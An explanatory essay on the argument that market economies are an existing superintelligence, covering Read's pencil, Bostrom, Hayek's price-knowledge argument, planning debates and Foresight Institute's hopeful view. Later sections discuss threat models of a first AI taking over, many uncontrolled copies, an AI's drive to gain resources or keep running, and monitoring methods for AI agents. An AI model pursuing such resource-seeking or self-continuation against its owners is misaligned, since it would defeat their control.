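# Market Economies as an Existing Superintelligence in Arguments About AI Risk

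## What it means to call a market a superintelligence

A market economy is one in which prices and private decisions, rather than a central plan, guide most production and exchange. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as an existing superintelligence, a system that solves problems far beyond any single person's ability and that people have lived with for centuries. Some of them take the market as evidence that something much more capable than a human being can still serve human beings, while others take it as evidence that such things escape human control. Much of the disagreement is about what participants contribute to a market and how their reactions change what it does next.

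The usual illustration is a pencil. Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) traces an ordinary American pencil back through its suppliers. The cedar grows in Northern California and Oregon, and a mill in San Leandro cuts it into slats. The graphite comes from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), the clay from Mississippi, one of the waxes from Mexico, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. These suppliers depend on others, such as the makers of saws and rope, the cooks in the logging camps, and the men who poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill. Read claimed that millions of people contribute and that none of them, including the president of the pencil company, knows how to make a pencil.

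The factory's staff know how to put a pencil together, but they start from slats, graphite and brass that other people made by methods the staff could not reproduce. Those suppliers depend on others in the same way. Read also pointed out that hardly anyone in the chain works for the sake of pencils, and some may never have seen one. Each person trades a small piece of skill for goods they want. American factories in Read's day still made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

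No one directs the supply of cedar, brass and graphite for pencils, yet the right quantities keep arriving at the right place. Read credited this to the "Invisible Hand" and, behind it, God. He did not call the arrangement itself intelligent, though it is easy to see why someone might. He used the example to argue that governments should leave people free to produce and trade. It is good evidence that very complicated coordination can happen without a director, but much weaker evidence that the results are good for people, because a pencil is a harmless thing that its buyers want, and Read does not consider products or side effects that anyone would object to.

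### The terms

The **price system** is the set of interlinked prices through which buyers and sellers adjust to one another. When graphite becomes scarce, its price rises and pencil makers use less of it, whether or not they know why it is scarce. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point using tin.

An **optimizer** is a process that reliably pushes outcomes toward some measure, whether or not it has intentions. Natural selection is an optimizer because it produces animals that are good at leaving offspring, even though it has no aims. A market is also one, at least roughly. Firms that find cheaper ways to make what buyers will pay for tend to grow, and firms that spend more than they earn tend to close, so production shifts over time toward whatever is profitable. Profit is not the same as human welfare, because a want affects what a market produces only if someone has money to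 spend on it.

**Alignment** is the degree to which a system produces what people want. AI researchers mostly use the word for machines. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book about cooperation and technology, also applies it to human institutions, and describes alignment as a problem that civilization has worked on for thousands of years. The comparison between markets and AI depends on this wider use. It is also vague about who "people" are, since they may be everyone, the customers, or the customers with the most to spend.

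In most of this debate, a **superintelligence** is a system that far outperforms any individual human at most kinds of intellectual task. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at arithmetic.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms.

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A software copy of a human brain that ran ten thousand times faster than the original could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
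- *Collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom's yardstick is the gap between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

If a market is any of these, it is a collective superintelligence. Its members think at ordinary human speed, and the whole is often slower than they are. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, notes how slowly companies, governments and academic fields move compared with their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person. The company developed the procedures and incentives that shape this reaction months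 or years earlier. Much of a market economy is also slow. The price of graphite can change within a day, but a new mine takes years to open.

A market is not a quality superintelligence either. Bostrom argues that collectives excel at problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. Making pencils is one such problem, because the logger doesn't need to understand the chemistry of the eraser. Other problems have so many interlocking parts that dividing the labor doesn't help, and many ordinary minds may not be able to replace one extraordinary mind on these. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have written *In Search of Lost Time*.

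Bostrom's definition complicates calling the market a superintelligence, because it sets the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. To show what would meet this threshold, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's rank appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 such scientists alive at once. The present market economy falls far short of this. It is part of the collective intelligence that a superintelligence, on his definition, would have to surpass, though he allows that humanity today might count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

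Writers who call the market superintelligent are therefore using a lower standard than Bostrom's, since they require it only to exceed what one person could do alone. The pencil example shows that the market meets this standard in production and distribution, but not that it does so in every intellectual task. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had declined to call companies or the scientific community superintelligent because they "are not intellects".

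Bostrom points out that his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a society with more of it is wiser or better off. He describes an organization of superbly coordinated knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but that neglects some danger to its own existence and collapses after a short burst of growth. Calling the market a superintelligence therefore implies only that it is capable. Claims about whether it serves people, or whether anyone can steer it, need separate support.

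### The market and the corporation

Many people who speak of existing superintelligences have corporations in mind. In a November 2025 talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl listed corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as systems with capabilities that humans do not have on their own. His list did not include markets, which are different from corporations.

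The Eberhard Faber Pencil Company, which made the Mongol 482, had a president and a factory in which investors had put four million dollars. Like any company of that size, it had owners, managers and some plan for how many pencils to make, and its employees mostly acted on instructions. If it dumped lacquer into a river, its managers could order a halt, its owners could replace the managers, and a court could fine it. The network that connects the company to its graphite mines and sawmills has no president and no address where a court could send an order. A government can tax graphite or ban a lacquer, but that changes the terms on which people trade, and they rearrange the network in ways that nobody in the government chose.

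Evidence about corporations does not transfer directly to markets. When a company harms the public to raise its profits, it shows that the managers who plan its actions, or its owners, can have bad aims. A market may cause harm that nobody wanted or even noticed. Likewise, a regulator's success in restraining one firm does not show that anyone controls the wider economy. The distinction between corporations and markets is not always sharp, because a very large company can dictate prices to thousands of suppliers, and to that extent it plans part of the market.

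Some writers also substitute "civilization" for "market". Mark Miller (2018), in *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, applies the claim to civilization, and so does Foresight Institute, which counts constitutions and other political institutions as part of the system. This claim is broader and probably safer, since courts and legislatures can repair some of the damage that trade does. But a success of the American Constitution then counts in favor of civilization, and only indirectly in favor of markets. Even Read's pencil depends on government as well as trade, since he names lighthouse keepers among its makers and governments have long employed many of them.

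*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, uses the same vocabulary to make a different argument, that markets are probably steering humanity toward an artificial superintelligence that no one will be able to control. In this argument the market produces a superintelligence, which could be true even if a market is nothing like a superintelligence itself.

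### Two inferences from the same premise

The hopeful argument is that markets are superhuman and serve people, so superhuman optimization can serve people. The claim that markets serve people depends on two others, one about the participants and one about feedback.

1. A market economy does things far beyond the ability of any individual human.
2. The people who take part in it trade by choice, and so only when they expect to be better off by their own standards. *(Concerns human participants.)*
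3. When a product or a firm fails people they stop paying for it, and the loss changes what producers do next. *(Concerns feedback.)*
4. So the market economy serves people.
5. So superhuman optimization can serve people.

The alarmed argument also starts from the premise that markets are superhuman. Its other premise is that no one controls them, and its conclusion is that people have already lost control of one superhuman system. This argument, too, has a premise of each kind.

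1. A market economy does things far beyond the ability of any individual human.
2. The people who take part in it each respond to prices and competitors, and no person or group among them directs the whole. *(Concerns human participants.)*
3. When the whole does harm, the people who suffer or foresee the harm have no dependable way to make it stop. *(Concerns feedback.)*
4. So no one controls the market economy.
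5. So people have already lost control of one superhuman system.

The two conclusions do not contradict each other. A system might serve people well while nobody steers it. Read believed this, and he took the absence of a "master mind" as a reason for confidence. The two arguments conflict directly over feedback. When a customer stops buying bad pencils, the pencil maker loses income. Someone who lives downstream of the lacquer works and buys no pencils has no such effect on the maker. The hopeful premise describes the customer and the alarmed premise describes the neighbor, so both can be accurate. How much harm falls on people in the neighbor's position, and what besides purchases can correct it, are factual questions that the form of either argument cannot settle.

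The conclusion of each argument also goes slightly beyond what its premises support. For the hopeful argument, one good example is enough to show that superhuman optimization can serve people, but not how often it will. The example also applies to AI only if AI shares the features that made the market serve people. The main doubt is about the participants, because a market consists of people who bring to it the wants it is supposed to satisfy and who can refuse a bad bargain, while an AI system need not contain any such people.

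The alarmed argument is weak where it says that people have "lost" control of the economy, since this implies that they once had it, and it is not obvious when that was. People may also be able to restrain a market that no one directs. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* suggests that people might find it easier to "unplug" the New York Stock Exchange than a very valuable AI. The comparison is effective because shutting the exchange would clearly be hard. But governments regulate exchanges without shutting them, so the alarmed argument also needs to show that such restraints come too late or do too little.

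### Five positions

Writers who take up the comparison fall into roughly five camps, and some of them belong to more than one.

- The hopeful reading, which Foresight Institute states most directly, holds that civilization, with voluntary exchange at its center, already serves people at superhuman scale, and that new AI systems should join it as further participants.
- On the alarmed reading, markets already operate beyond human control, and they are a warning of what more capable optimizers would do.
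- A historical view places AI as the latest in a line of impersonal systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, that people have had to learn to live with; Weyl's position is close to this one.
- Skeptics of the comparison answer that markets are not superintelligent in the sense that matters for AI risk, whatever they achieve in production.
- The dependence view holds that markets serve people only for as long as they need people as workers and customers, so that machines able to fill those roles could weaken the service without anyone deciding to end it.

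## Hayek's argument that prices use knowledge no one person has

Both arguments start from the premise that a market economy does things far beyond any one person's ability. Read's pencil is an example, but his only explanation was the Invisible Hand. The best-known explanation is in Hayek's (1945) *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a short article against central economic planning. He argued that prices let people act on facts they do not know, including facts that nobody could have collected in one place.

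### The problem as Hayek restated it

Hayek starts from an imaginary case in which a single mind knows what everybody wants, what resources exist and what people can make from them. Finding the best use of the resources is then a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. In their solution, the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use. Suppose one factory could replace a ton of tin with two tons of copper, while another would need five tons of copper to replace its ton of tin. If the first factory trades a ton of tin to the second for three or four tons of copper, both gain. Once the rates are equal, no further trade of tin for copper can benefit both.

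According to Hayek, society never faces this problem, because no one ever has all the information it assumes. Facts about local circumstances, skills and wants are known to the people who come across them. Each person knows only a few of these facts, and what one person knows sometimes contradicts what another knows. Hayek restates the economic problem as how to make good use of this **dispersed knowledge**.

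The restatement turns the dispute over planning into one about who should plan, because anyone who decides what to do with resources is planning, whether they run a ministry or a grocery. Under central planning, one authority draws up a single plan for the whole economy, while under competition many people plan separately for their own affairs. Hayek judges the two arrangements by which makes fuller use of the knowledge that people already have. The result could change if someone found a better way to collect that knowledge, and some people now expect AI to provide one.

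### The "man on the spot"

Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts may hold the best available scientific knowledge. He cares more about what he calls knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. This knowledge doesn't consist of general laws, and much of it is worthless a week later. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to leave half empty. An estate agent knows which houses are for sale this week. An arbitrageur, who buys where a good is cheap and sells where it is expensive, knows that today's price in one town is out of line with the price in another.

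Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, people could draw up a plan once and follow it for years. But even a large, highly mechanized plant has to adjust every day, for example when a supplier fails to deliver or the roof needs tiles. Somebody nearby has to step in, because a central office would hear of most such problems too late.

The office would also receive statistics that omit important details. A statistician compiling a figure for national tin stocks adds together lots that differ in grade and location, but those differences matter to a manufacturer who needs a particular grade by Friday. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot", who sees the circumstances directly.

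That solves only half the problem. The man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings, yet almost anything that happens in the world might affect what he should do. Hayek argues that the man needs very little of this information. He needs to know how much harder canvas bags have become to get compared with paper bags and the other things he uses or makes, but not why. He can make that comparison from their prices.

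### Tin

Hayek asks his readers to imagine that someone has found a new use for tin, or that a source of tin has disappeared. Users of tin need to know only that some of the tin they used to buy now earns more elsewhere, and that they must therefore use less. They do not need to know which of the two events happened, or where. Some of them turn to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes and to everything made from any of these materials. Most of the people who make these adjustments do not know the original cause.

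In a simple example, three units of tin are for sale, and five firms could each use one. A unit is worth $90 to one firm, $70 to a cannery, $50 to a toy maker, and $30 and $20 to the other two. If the price were below $30, at least four firms would want the three units. If it were above $50, at most two would, and at least one unit would go unsold. The price therefore settles between $30 and $50, say at $40.

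Then a sixth firm discovers a use for tin worth $80. At $40, four firms now want three units, and they bid against each other until the price passes $50 and the toy maker drops out. The price can't go above $70, because the cannery would then drop out too. Say it settles at $60.

| Most the firm would pay for a unit | Before, at $40 | After, at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | buys | buys |
| $80 (the new use) | not yet in the market | buys |
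| $70 (cannery) | buys | buys |
| $50 (toy maker) | buys | goes without |
| $30 | goes without | goes without |
| $20 | goes without | goes without |
| Total value of the tin in use | $210 | $240 |

The toy maker gives up a use worth $50, making room for one worth $80, without learning that the new use exists. If a mine had closed instead, leaving two units for the original five firms, the price would again have risen to between $50 and $70, and the toy maker would again have dropped out. The two events look the same to the toy maker, and dropping out is the right response to both.

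A planner who wanted the same result would need to know all six valuations and would have reason to distrust them. If a ministry gives tin to whoever reports the greatest need, the toy maker has an incentive to report $500. In a market, the toy maker can get the tin only by outbidding the cannery, which means paying at least $70 for something worth $50 to it.

Hayek called the price system a "marvel" to shock readers who took it for granted, but his claims for it were fairly modest. He thought that its adjustments are probably never perfect, and that it works less well when prices are rigid. He did not say that it is the best imaginable arrangement. He said that people had stumbled on it without understanding it, and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept some of its valued features, especially people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge in it.

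The price also leaves out the reason for the scarcity. This saves the toy maker trouble, but the reason may matter to other people. If the mine closed because its waste was poisoning a river, or if the new use for tin is in a weapon, the toy maker sees the same $60 and responds in the same way. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a related problem inside software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, and a manager may know how vulnerable those users are. Gogoll argues that nothing comparable to the price system brings such facts together, so the company can do harm even though its staff together know enough to prevent it.

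### Competition as discovery

In the 1945 article, the knowledge mostly exists already, and prices make it useful to people who lack it. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, goes further, arguing that competition turns up facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Similarly, economists who assume that firms already know the cheapest methods and what customers want are assuming that competition has already uncovered these facts.

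Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, points out that users of tin don't know how much they could save until they have to try. Suppose the cannery in the tin example could use a different coating that does the same job for $45. While tin cost $40, it had no reason to look for one. At $60 it looks, finds the coating and switches. The cannery would now pay no more than $45 for tin, so the price falls back to between $45 and $50 and the toy maker can buy again. The tin now produces $220 of value (90 + 80 + 50), and the cannery adds $25 by getting its $70 of value at a cost of $45, for a total of $245. A planner with a complete and honest list of the six valuations would have stopped at $240, because no one knew about the coating when the planner drew up the list.

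Hayek admitted that this theory is hard to test. If nobody knows in advance which facts there are to discover, nobody can measure what share of them competition finds. He thought observers could check only whether societies that rely on competition do better than others, and that history showed they do. This is rather indirect evidence for the stronger claim, since such societies differ from others in many ways besides competition.

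### An order without a purpose

The same lecture explains what Hayek meant by a **spontaneous order**, a pattern that arises from many people's separate actions without anyone designing it or giving it a purpose. He contrasted it with an organization, such as a firm or a household, in which someone uses resources to serve a single ranking of goals. He thought calling both "economies" was misleading, and proposed the word *catallaxy* for the market order.

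A market in this sense serves the various, often conflicting goals of the people in it and has no goals of its own. Hayek accepted that a market does not generally satisfy the ends most people think more important before the less important ones, and he believed that much of the hostility to markets came from this. He also did not think anyone could express the value of the outcome as a sum, so he would presumably have objected to the $210 and $240 above, which treat a dollar as worth the same to every user. He claimed instead that a market improves the prospects of a person picked at random, without guaranteeing anything to anyone in particular. He compared it to a game of skill and luck whose rules make the total winnings as large as possible but leave each player's share partly to chance.

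This complicates the description of the market as an optimizer. Production shifts toward whatever is profitable, but in Hayek's view nobody has chosen profitability as the goal of the whole. A market therefore cannot have the wrong goal, as an AI system might if its designers specified the goal badly, but it can still produce results that nobody wants. Asking whether a market is aligned then means asking whose purposes it helps and how much, and Hayek's argument about knowledge is not enough to answer that.

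Hayek also described how the order corrects itself. People's plans come to fit together through negative feedback, in which a deviation sets off a change that reduces it. The toy maker who had counted on tin at $40 is disappointed and has to make another plan. In the lecture, Hayek treated such disappointments as necessary because they show people that their expectations no longer match the facts.

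### The original target

Hayek was joining a debate that had been going on since Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a socialist economy could not calculate. Mises accepted that people under socialism might still trade consumer goods such as cigars and cigarettes, even using money. But the state would own every factory, mine and machine. Nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Planners could decide that they wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine more than 500 of oil, but they could not work out the cheapest way to produce the wine. To choose between damming a stream for electricity and extending a coal mine, they would have to compare quantities of steel, labor and land with no common unit. Mises conceded that calculation in money also leaves things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil.

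The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 with a model that the economist Jacek Kochanowicz summarizes in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Consumers buy freely. The state owns the firms and instructs their managers to minimize costs and to produce until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. A Central Planning Board sets input prices by trial and error, raising a price when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus. Lange proposed placing a statue of Mises in the Board's hall because he had made socialists face the problem.

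Lange's Board could handle the basic tin example. If it had set the price at $40 when the new use appeared, it would have seen four orders for three units and raised the price until one firm withdrew, without needing to know any firm's valuation. To this extent, Lange's scheme already used the method that Hayek later described as economizing on knowledge. Hayek's reply in 1940, as Kochanowicz reports it, was mostly about the managers. An army of controllers would have to check the managers' calculations, and it was unclear what would stop the managers from cheating. The 1945 article suggests a further difficulty. A board can set a price for "tin", but a buyer wants a certain grade at a certain place and time, so the board would have to set an enormous number of prices.

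In a mid-1960s essay on the computer and the market, Lange wrote that if he were answering Hayek again, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations, but a poor one, because it works slowly, overshoots and may never settle. He accepted, however, that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the computer's forecasts would still have to be confirmed in the market. He thought the computer's real advantage was in planning long-term investment, because current prices are a poor guide to conditions that the investment itself will change.

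People who call the market a superintelligence share Lange's picture of it as a kind of computer, which suggests that a better computer could replace it. Hayek partly agreed. In the 1968 lecture he said that a society could produce more than it does under competition if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available at a central point to enter into a computer. He did not believe anyone could meet this condition, and he thought it unfair to judge markets against a standard that no known method could reach.

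### AI planners

Some people think modern AI has brought "AI socialism" within reach, with an AI working out the best allocation for a central planner. In a Project Syndicate column, Daron Acemoglu (2023) says he thinks this hope raises only a superficial objection to Hayek. One of his reasons is about power more than knowledge, since even a planner who could compute everything would hold a dangerous amount of power. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had sufficient information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could.

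Acemoglu also quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. The remark may not support that inference. Hayek's explanation was that statisticians have to lump together things that differ, which is less of an obstacle than it was in 1945 because modern software can often keep a separate record of every shipment and machine. Other obstacles remain however detailed the records are, such as facts that people have a reason to hide or that nobody has yet discovered.

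Marian Tupy and the economist Peter Boettke argue in the Wall Street Journal (2025) that an AI cannot generate genuine prices or bear entrepreneurial risk. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*, they add that a computer can't collect prices the way it could collect physical facts, because prices arise only when people bid against each other for scarce things. If nobody bids for steel, a planner can't tell whether sending it to railways instead of hospitals creates value or destroys it.

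This is Mises's argument again. It is persuasive against a planner who has abolished buying and selling, but it is less clear that it excludes machines. Someone has to guess what people will want in five years, and has to lose something if the guess is wrong. An AI system with its own budget could perhaps do this, but it would then be one trader among others, not a planner. Tupy and Boettke argue well that an economy needs trade, but less convincingly that the traders have to be people.

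Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defense of markets and democracy for the far future, distinguishes aggregating information from eliciting it. Aggregating information means putting together what people have already revealed. Computers have made this much easier, and better AI would make it easier still. Eliciting information means getting people to reveal it, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI could replace markets here. A shopper could not write down how much comfort she would give up for a cheaper chair, but she reveals something about it when she chooses between two chairs with price tags. On a stronger reading, which they draw from Hayek's 1968 lecture, there was no fact about her preference until she chose.

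How far this protects markets from AI planners depends on which reading is right. If the preference already exists and is merely hard to put into words, an AI that has watched millions of people choose chairs might predict her choice well enough. But it would have learned from choices made at real prices, and its predictions would go out of date if the planner abolished those prices. On the stronger reading, there is nothing for it to predict. The cannery example falls between the two. The coating would have worked whether or not the cannery tried it, so an AI good at chemistry might have found it without being prompted by the price of tin. It would still have needed a reason to work on coatings for tin cans rather than on one of many other problems.

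### The cost of computing a plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, grants planners the knowledge that Hayek said they could not have, and asks how long it would take them to compute a plan. He considers the method of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who wanted to plan by linear programming. In this method, planners choose the quantity of every good to maximize a weighted total, subject to limits on resources and technology.

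For *n* quantities and *m* constraints, the best general guarantee is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *ε* is the error that the planners will tolerate. If the constraints increase in step with the quantities, the cost grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the error enters only through its logarithm.

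The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi assumes one second to be generous to the planners. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities, and the computation would take about a thousand years instead of one second.

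Shalizi considers several ways to make the planners' problem easier. They might compute only the right prices and let firms trade at them, but as far as anyone knows this is just as hard as computing the whole plan. They might also split the economy into parts and solve each on a separate processor, but the parts are not independent, if only because they all draw on the same supply of labor. If the planners ignore these connections, each processor becomes something like a firm, and the mismatches between processors become something like the disorder of a market.

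The figure of a thousand years deserves little weight, because a machine a million times faster than the desktop would need only about eight hours if it could run the method at full speed. Shalizi also notes that the formula is an upper bound, so real economies may have some structure that makes the problem easier, although he sees no good reason to expect this. The stronger part of his argument is how steeply computing time grows with the size of the problem. If the planners distinguish a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand locations, the faster machine needs some 30 million years. The philosophers Robson and Tosi (2025) write of the "technical impossibility" of coordinating whole economies by AI. Shalizi's argument supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody knows a method that would do it in a useful amount of time.

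If the best prices for a whole economy are too hard to compute, then buyers and sellers are not computing them either. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that people who trade in pairs can come close to a set of balanced prices in a time that grows only as *n*², so an economy a thousand times larger takes a million times as long. This is far quicker than computing the best prices, but the prices people reach depend on who happened to trade with whom along the way. A market evidently reaches some workable arrangement, but it does not solve the planner's problem at superhuman speed.

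Central planning and markets both have trouble with fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a pilot and a plane however few passengers are on it. No general method can plan such production efficiently, and economists' theorems showing that markets are efficient don't hold for it either. In practice, markets with large fixed costs tend toward monopoly. Shalizi also worries that a system with no plausible rival will let its masters take more and more of what it produces.

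Shalizi nevertheless agrees with Hayek, and with the early Lange, that people need a way to tell producers when a plan disappoints them. Even a perfectly computed plan would disappoint people, because they are guessing about what they will want. He knows of no proposal that gives producers this information as well as a record of what sells and what does not.

### One machine or many agents

If Hayek is right, a market works well because it leaves decisions to the many people who hold the relevant knowledge. That would make it a good precedent for systems of many agents, each acting on what it knows, but a poor one for a single powerful machine that makes the decisions itself. Thinking Machines, an AI company quoted in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, cited Hayek and wrote that gathering knowledge for a "centralized intelligence" runs into the same difficulty as central planning. DBx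 (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, responded to the quotation by adding that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, because a software agent, unlike an abacus, can bid for tin.

Anyone who cites the market to show that a single superintelligent planner could serve people therefore cannot rely on Hayek's explanation of why markets work. He may have been wrong, and AI may manage to centralize the knowledge that prices use. But then his main reason for leaving decisions with ordinary people would disappear, and the market's past success would be little evidence of how such a planner would behave. His argument also concerns only running a whole economy, and a machine could do a great deal of damage without being able to do that.

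The economist Alex Tabarrok predicts in Marginal Revolution that millions of AI systems will buy and sell alongside people, and that the economy will become harder to plan as these systems improve, because each has to account for what the others will do. More computing power would help the planner, but the agents the planner is trying to predict would also become more complicated.

Centralization might also come about through the market, without a government planning ministry. Large firms already run on internal plans. Shalizi borrows the economist Herbert Simon's image of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines, and who reports home about large green areas joined by red lines. Shalizi expects planning to work over larger areas as computing power grows. Acemoglu has a similar worry, which he considers deeper than AI socialism. In 2023 he had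 in mind Google and Microsoft, whose business is to centralize information, and he could imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. He concluded that people who share Hayek's preference for decentralization may now have to support regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

Hayek's argument about knowledge doesn't require the agents to be human. A program with information about a half-empty ship can act on it as well as a shipper can. But his argument about purposes depends on who the participants are. In the 1968 lecture, a market order serves its participants' goals, and if most participants are one day machines, those goals may belong mainly to the machines or their owners.

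## The hopeful reading that markets already serve people at superhuman scale

Hopeful writers expect machines to take part in markets and think this can go well. They argue that people's arrangements for cooperating have worked for centuries even with participants far more capable than any individual, such as large companies and states, and could work with AI systems too. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in a 2017 conference paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, that civilization is already a superintelligence that serves human interests. They later expanded the argument into an online book, *Gaming the Future*, for Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on advanced technologies.

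### Why civilization counts as superintelligent

Duettmann (2025), in the chapter *Skim the Manual*, measures a civilization's intelligence with a thought experiment that Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1988. An experimenter puts something in a box, passes problems in through a window, and offers rewards for solutions. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but does little else, and the rewards make almost no difference. A person in the box solves a wider range of problems. An industrial civilization, which includes algae, fish and Bell Labs, solves a far wider range still.

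By this test a civilization is more intelligent than a person, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Its advantage comes from combining what its members know. Duettmann's example is a post office. The clerk needs an address and a fee but doesn't need to know that the package is a birthday present for the customer's father, and the customer doesn't need to know about the trucks, airplanes and barcodes. Each uses the other's knowledge without learning it, much as people do through prices in Hayek's account. Duettmann compares this to building large programs out of small parts that send each other requests.

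Peterson and colleagues expect machines to supply a growing share of civilization's intelligence, but they consider the share more or less irrelevant because the whole will still be more intelligent than any part, whether person or program. They may be right about intelligence, but the box test doesn't measure who benefits. A civilization could do very well on it by solving only the problems of the rich, so Peterson and colleagues need a separate argument that civilization is aligned.

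### Why it counts as aligned

That argument depends on people's freedom to refuse. In Duettmann's example, Alice has a cow and wants fruit, Bob has fruit and wants grain, and Carole has grain and wants a cow. No direct swap between two of them would suit both. But Bob can give Alice his fruit in return for a promise of the cow, then trade that promise to Carole for her grain. Each of them ends up with something they prefer to what they had, and any of them can stop the deal by refusing. They don't have to agree about what is valuable or know why the others want what they do. Money makes deals like this possible among millions of strangers.

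A change is Pareto-preferred if at least one person gains by their own standards and nobody loses. Peterson and colleagues argue that voluntary exchange tends to move civilization through such changes. They call this tendency a tropism, like a plant's growth toward light. They contrast it with a utility function, a single measure of what a system is trying to achieve, and they think civilization is safer without one. In Bostrom's example, an AI that maximizes paperclips turns people into paperclips because nothing else counts toward its goal, whereas a paperclip manufacturer in a market has to buy its steel from people who want other things.

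Duettmann also responds to the complaint that competition makes markets as ruthless as nature. Prey animals hide from predators, but producers advertise to consumers, and consumers travel to stores to find producers. This suggests both sides expect to gain from trading. Two pencil makers may try to ruin each other, but they compete by offering everyone else better terms.

Duettmann cites living standards as evidence that civilization has served people. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 about one in ten did. In 1900 only a quarter of American households had running water, and six in a hundred young people finished high school. She argues that health, education and longer lives help people whatever their goals are, so people can count them as progress without first settling what is ultimately valuable.

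These gains are large, but voluntary exchange did not produce all of them. Many governments made schooling compulsory and paid for it with taxes, so the figures are better evidence for civilization as a whole than for trade. The authors' claims also vary in strength. In 2017 they wrote that civilization moves in Pareto-preferred directions "imperfectly", but in the book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute claims that civilization's interactions "steadily benefit without harming", which overlooks people harmed by trades they took no part in.

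### Adding AI systems to the framework

Some AI researchers have hoped to build one extremely capable system and give it the right goals. Peterson and colleagues call such a system a singleton if it comes to dominate the world, and they have two objections to aiming for one. First, the attempt could start a war, because a government that expects a rival to soon have a world-conquering AI has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. Second, nobody knows which goals to give it. For thousands of years philosophers have disagreed about what is good, and the technology may arrive before they agree. Peterson and colleagues see the project as a return to the old question of who should rule. They think political philosophy advanced when people began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler.

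They would instead spread AI systems among many owners with different goals and let the systems trade with people and each other. No system would have to be good, because each would be a small part of the world and would usually get more of what it wanted by following the common rules than by provoking everyone else. According to Foresight Institute, an AI's drive to gain resources or keep running is harmless if the AI can satisfy it only by offering something in return.

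Peterson and colleagues also address people who fear a sudden takeover by the first very capable AI. These people often hope its designers will be able to give it the right goal. Peterson and colleagues argue that designers with that much control could use it to prevent the takeover, and then release the technology to many parties at once.

The market proposal still requires each AI system to do roughly what its owner wants. If nobody can control a system, releasing many copies of it produces many uncontrolled systems, which may have similar goals and little reason to restrain each other. The proposal does, however, make the alignment problem smaller, because an AI that buys graphite for a pencil maker does not need a theory of human values.

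The paper approaches this smaller problem with ideas from economics, which studies how a principal can get an agent to act in the principal's interest. It lists six methods. The pencil maker could select an AI buyer with a good record, inspect its software, let it spend money only on graphite, explain which grade the factory needs, reward it for good purchases, and monitor the deliveries. Any one of these may fail, but another may catch what it misses. For example, a spending limit does not stop the buyer from choosing bad graphite in return for a kickback, but inspecting the deliveries might expose it.

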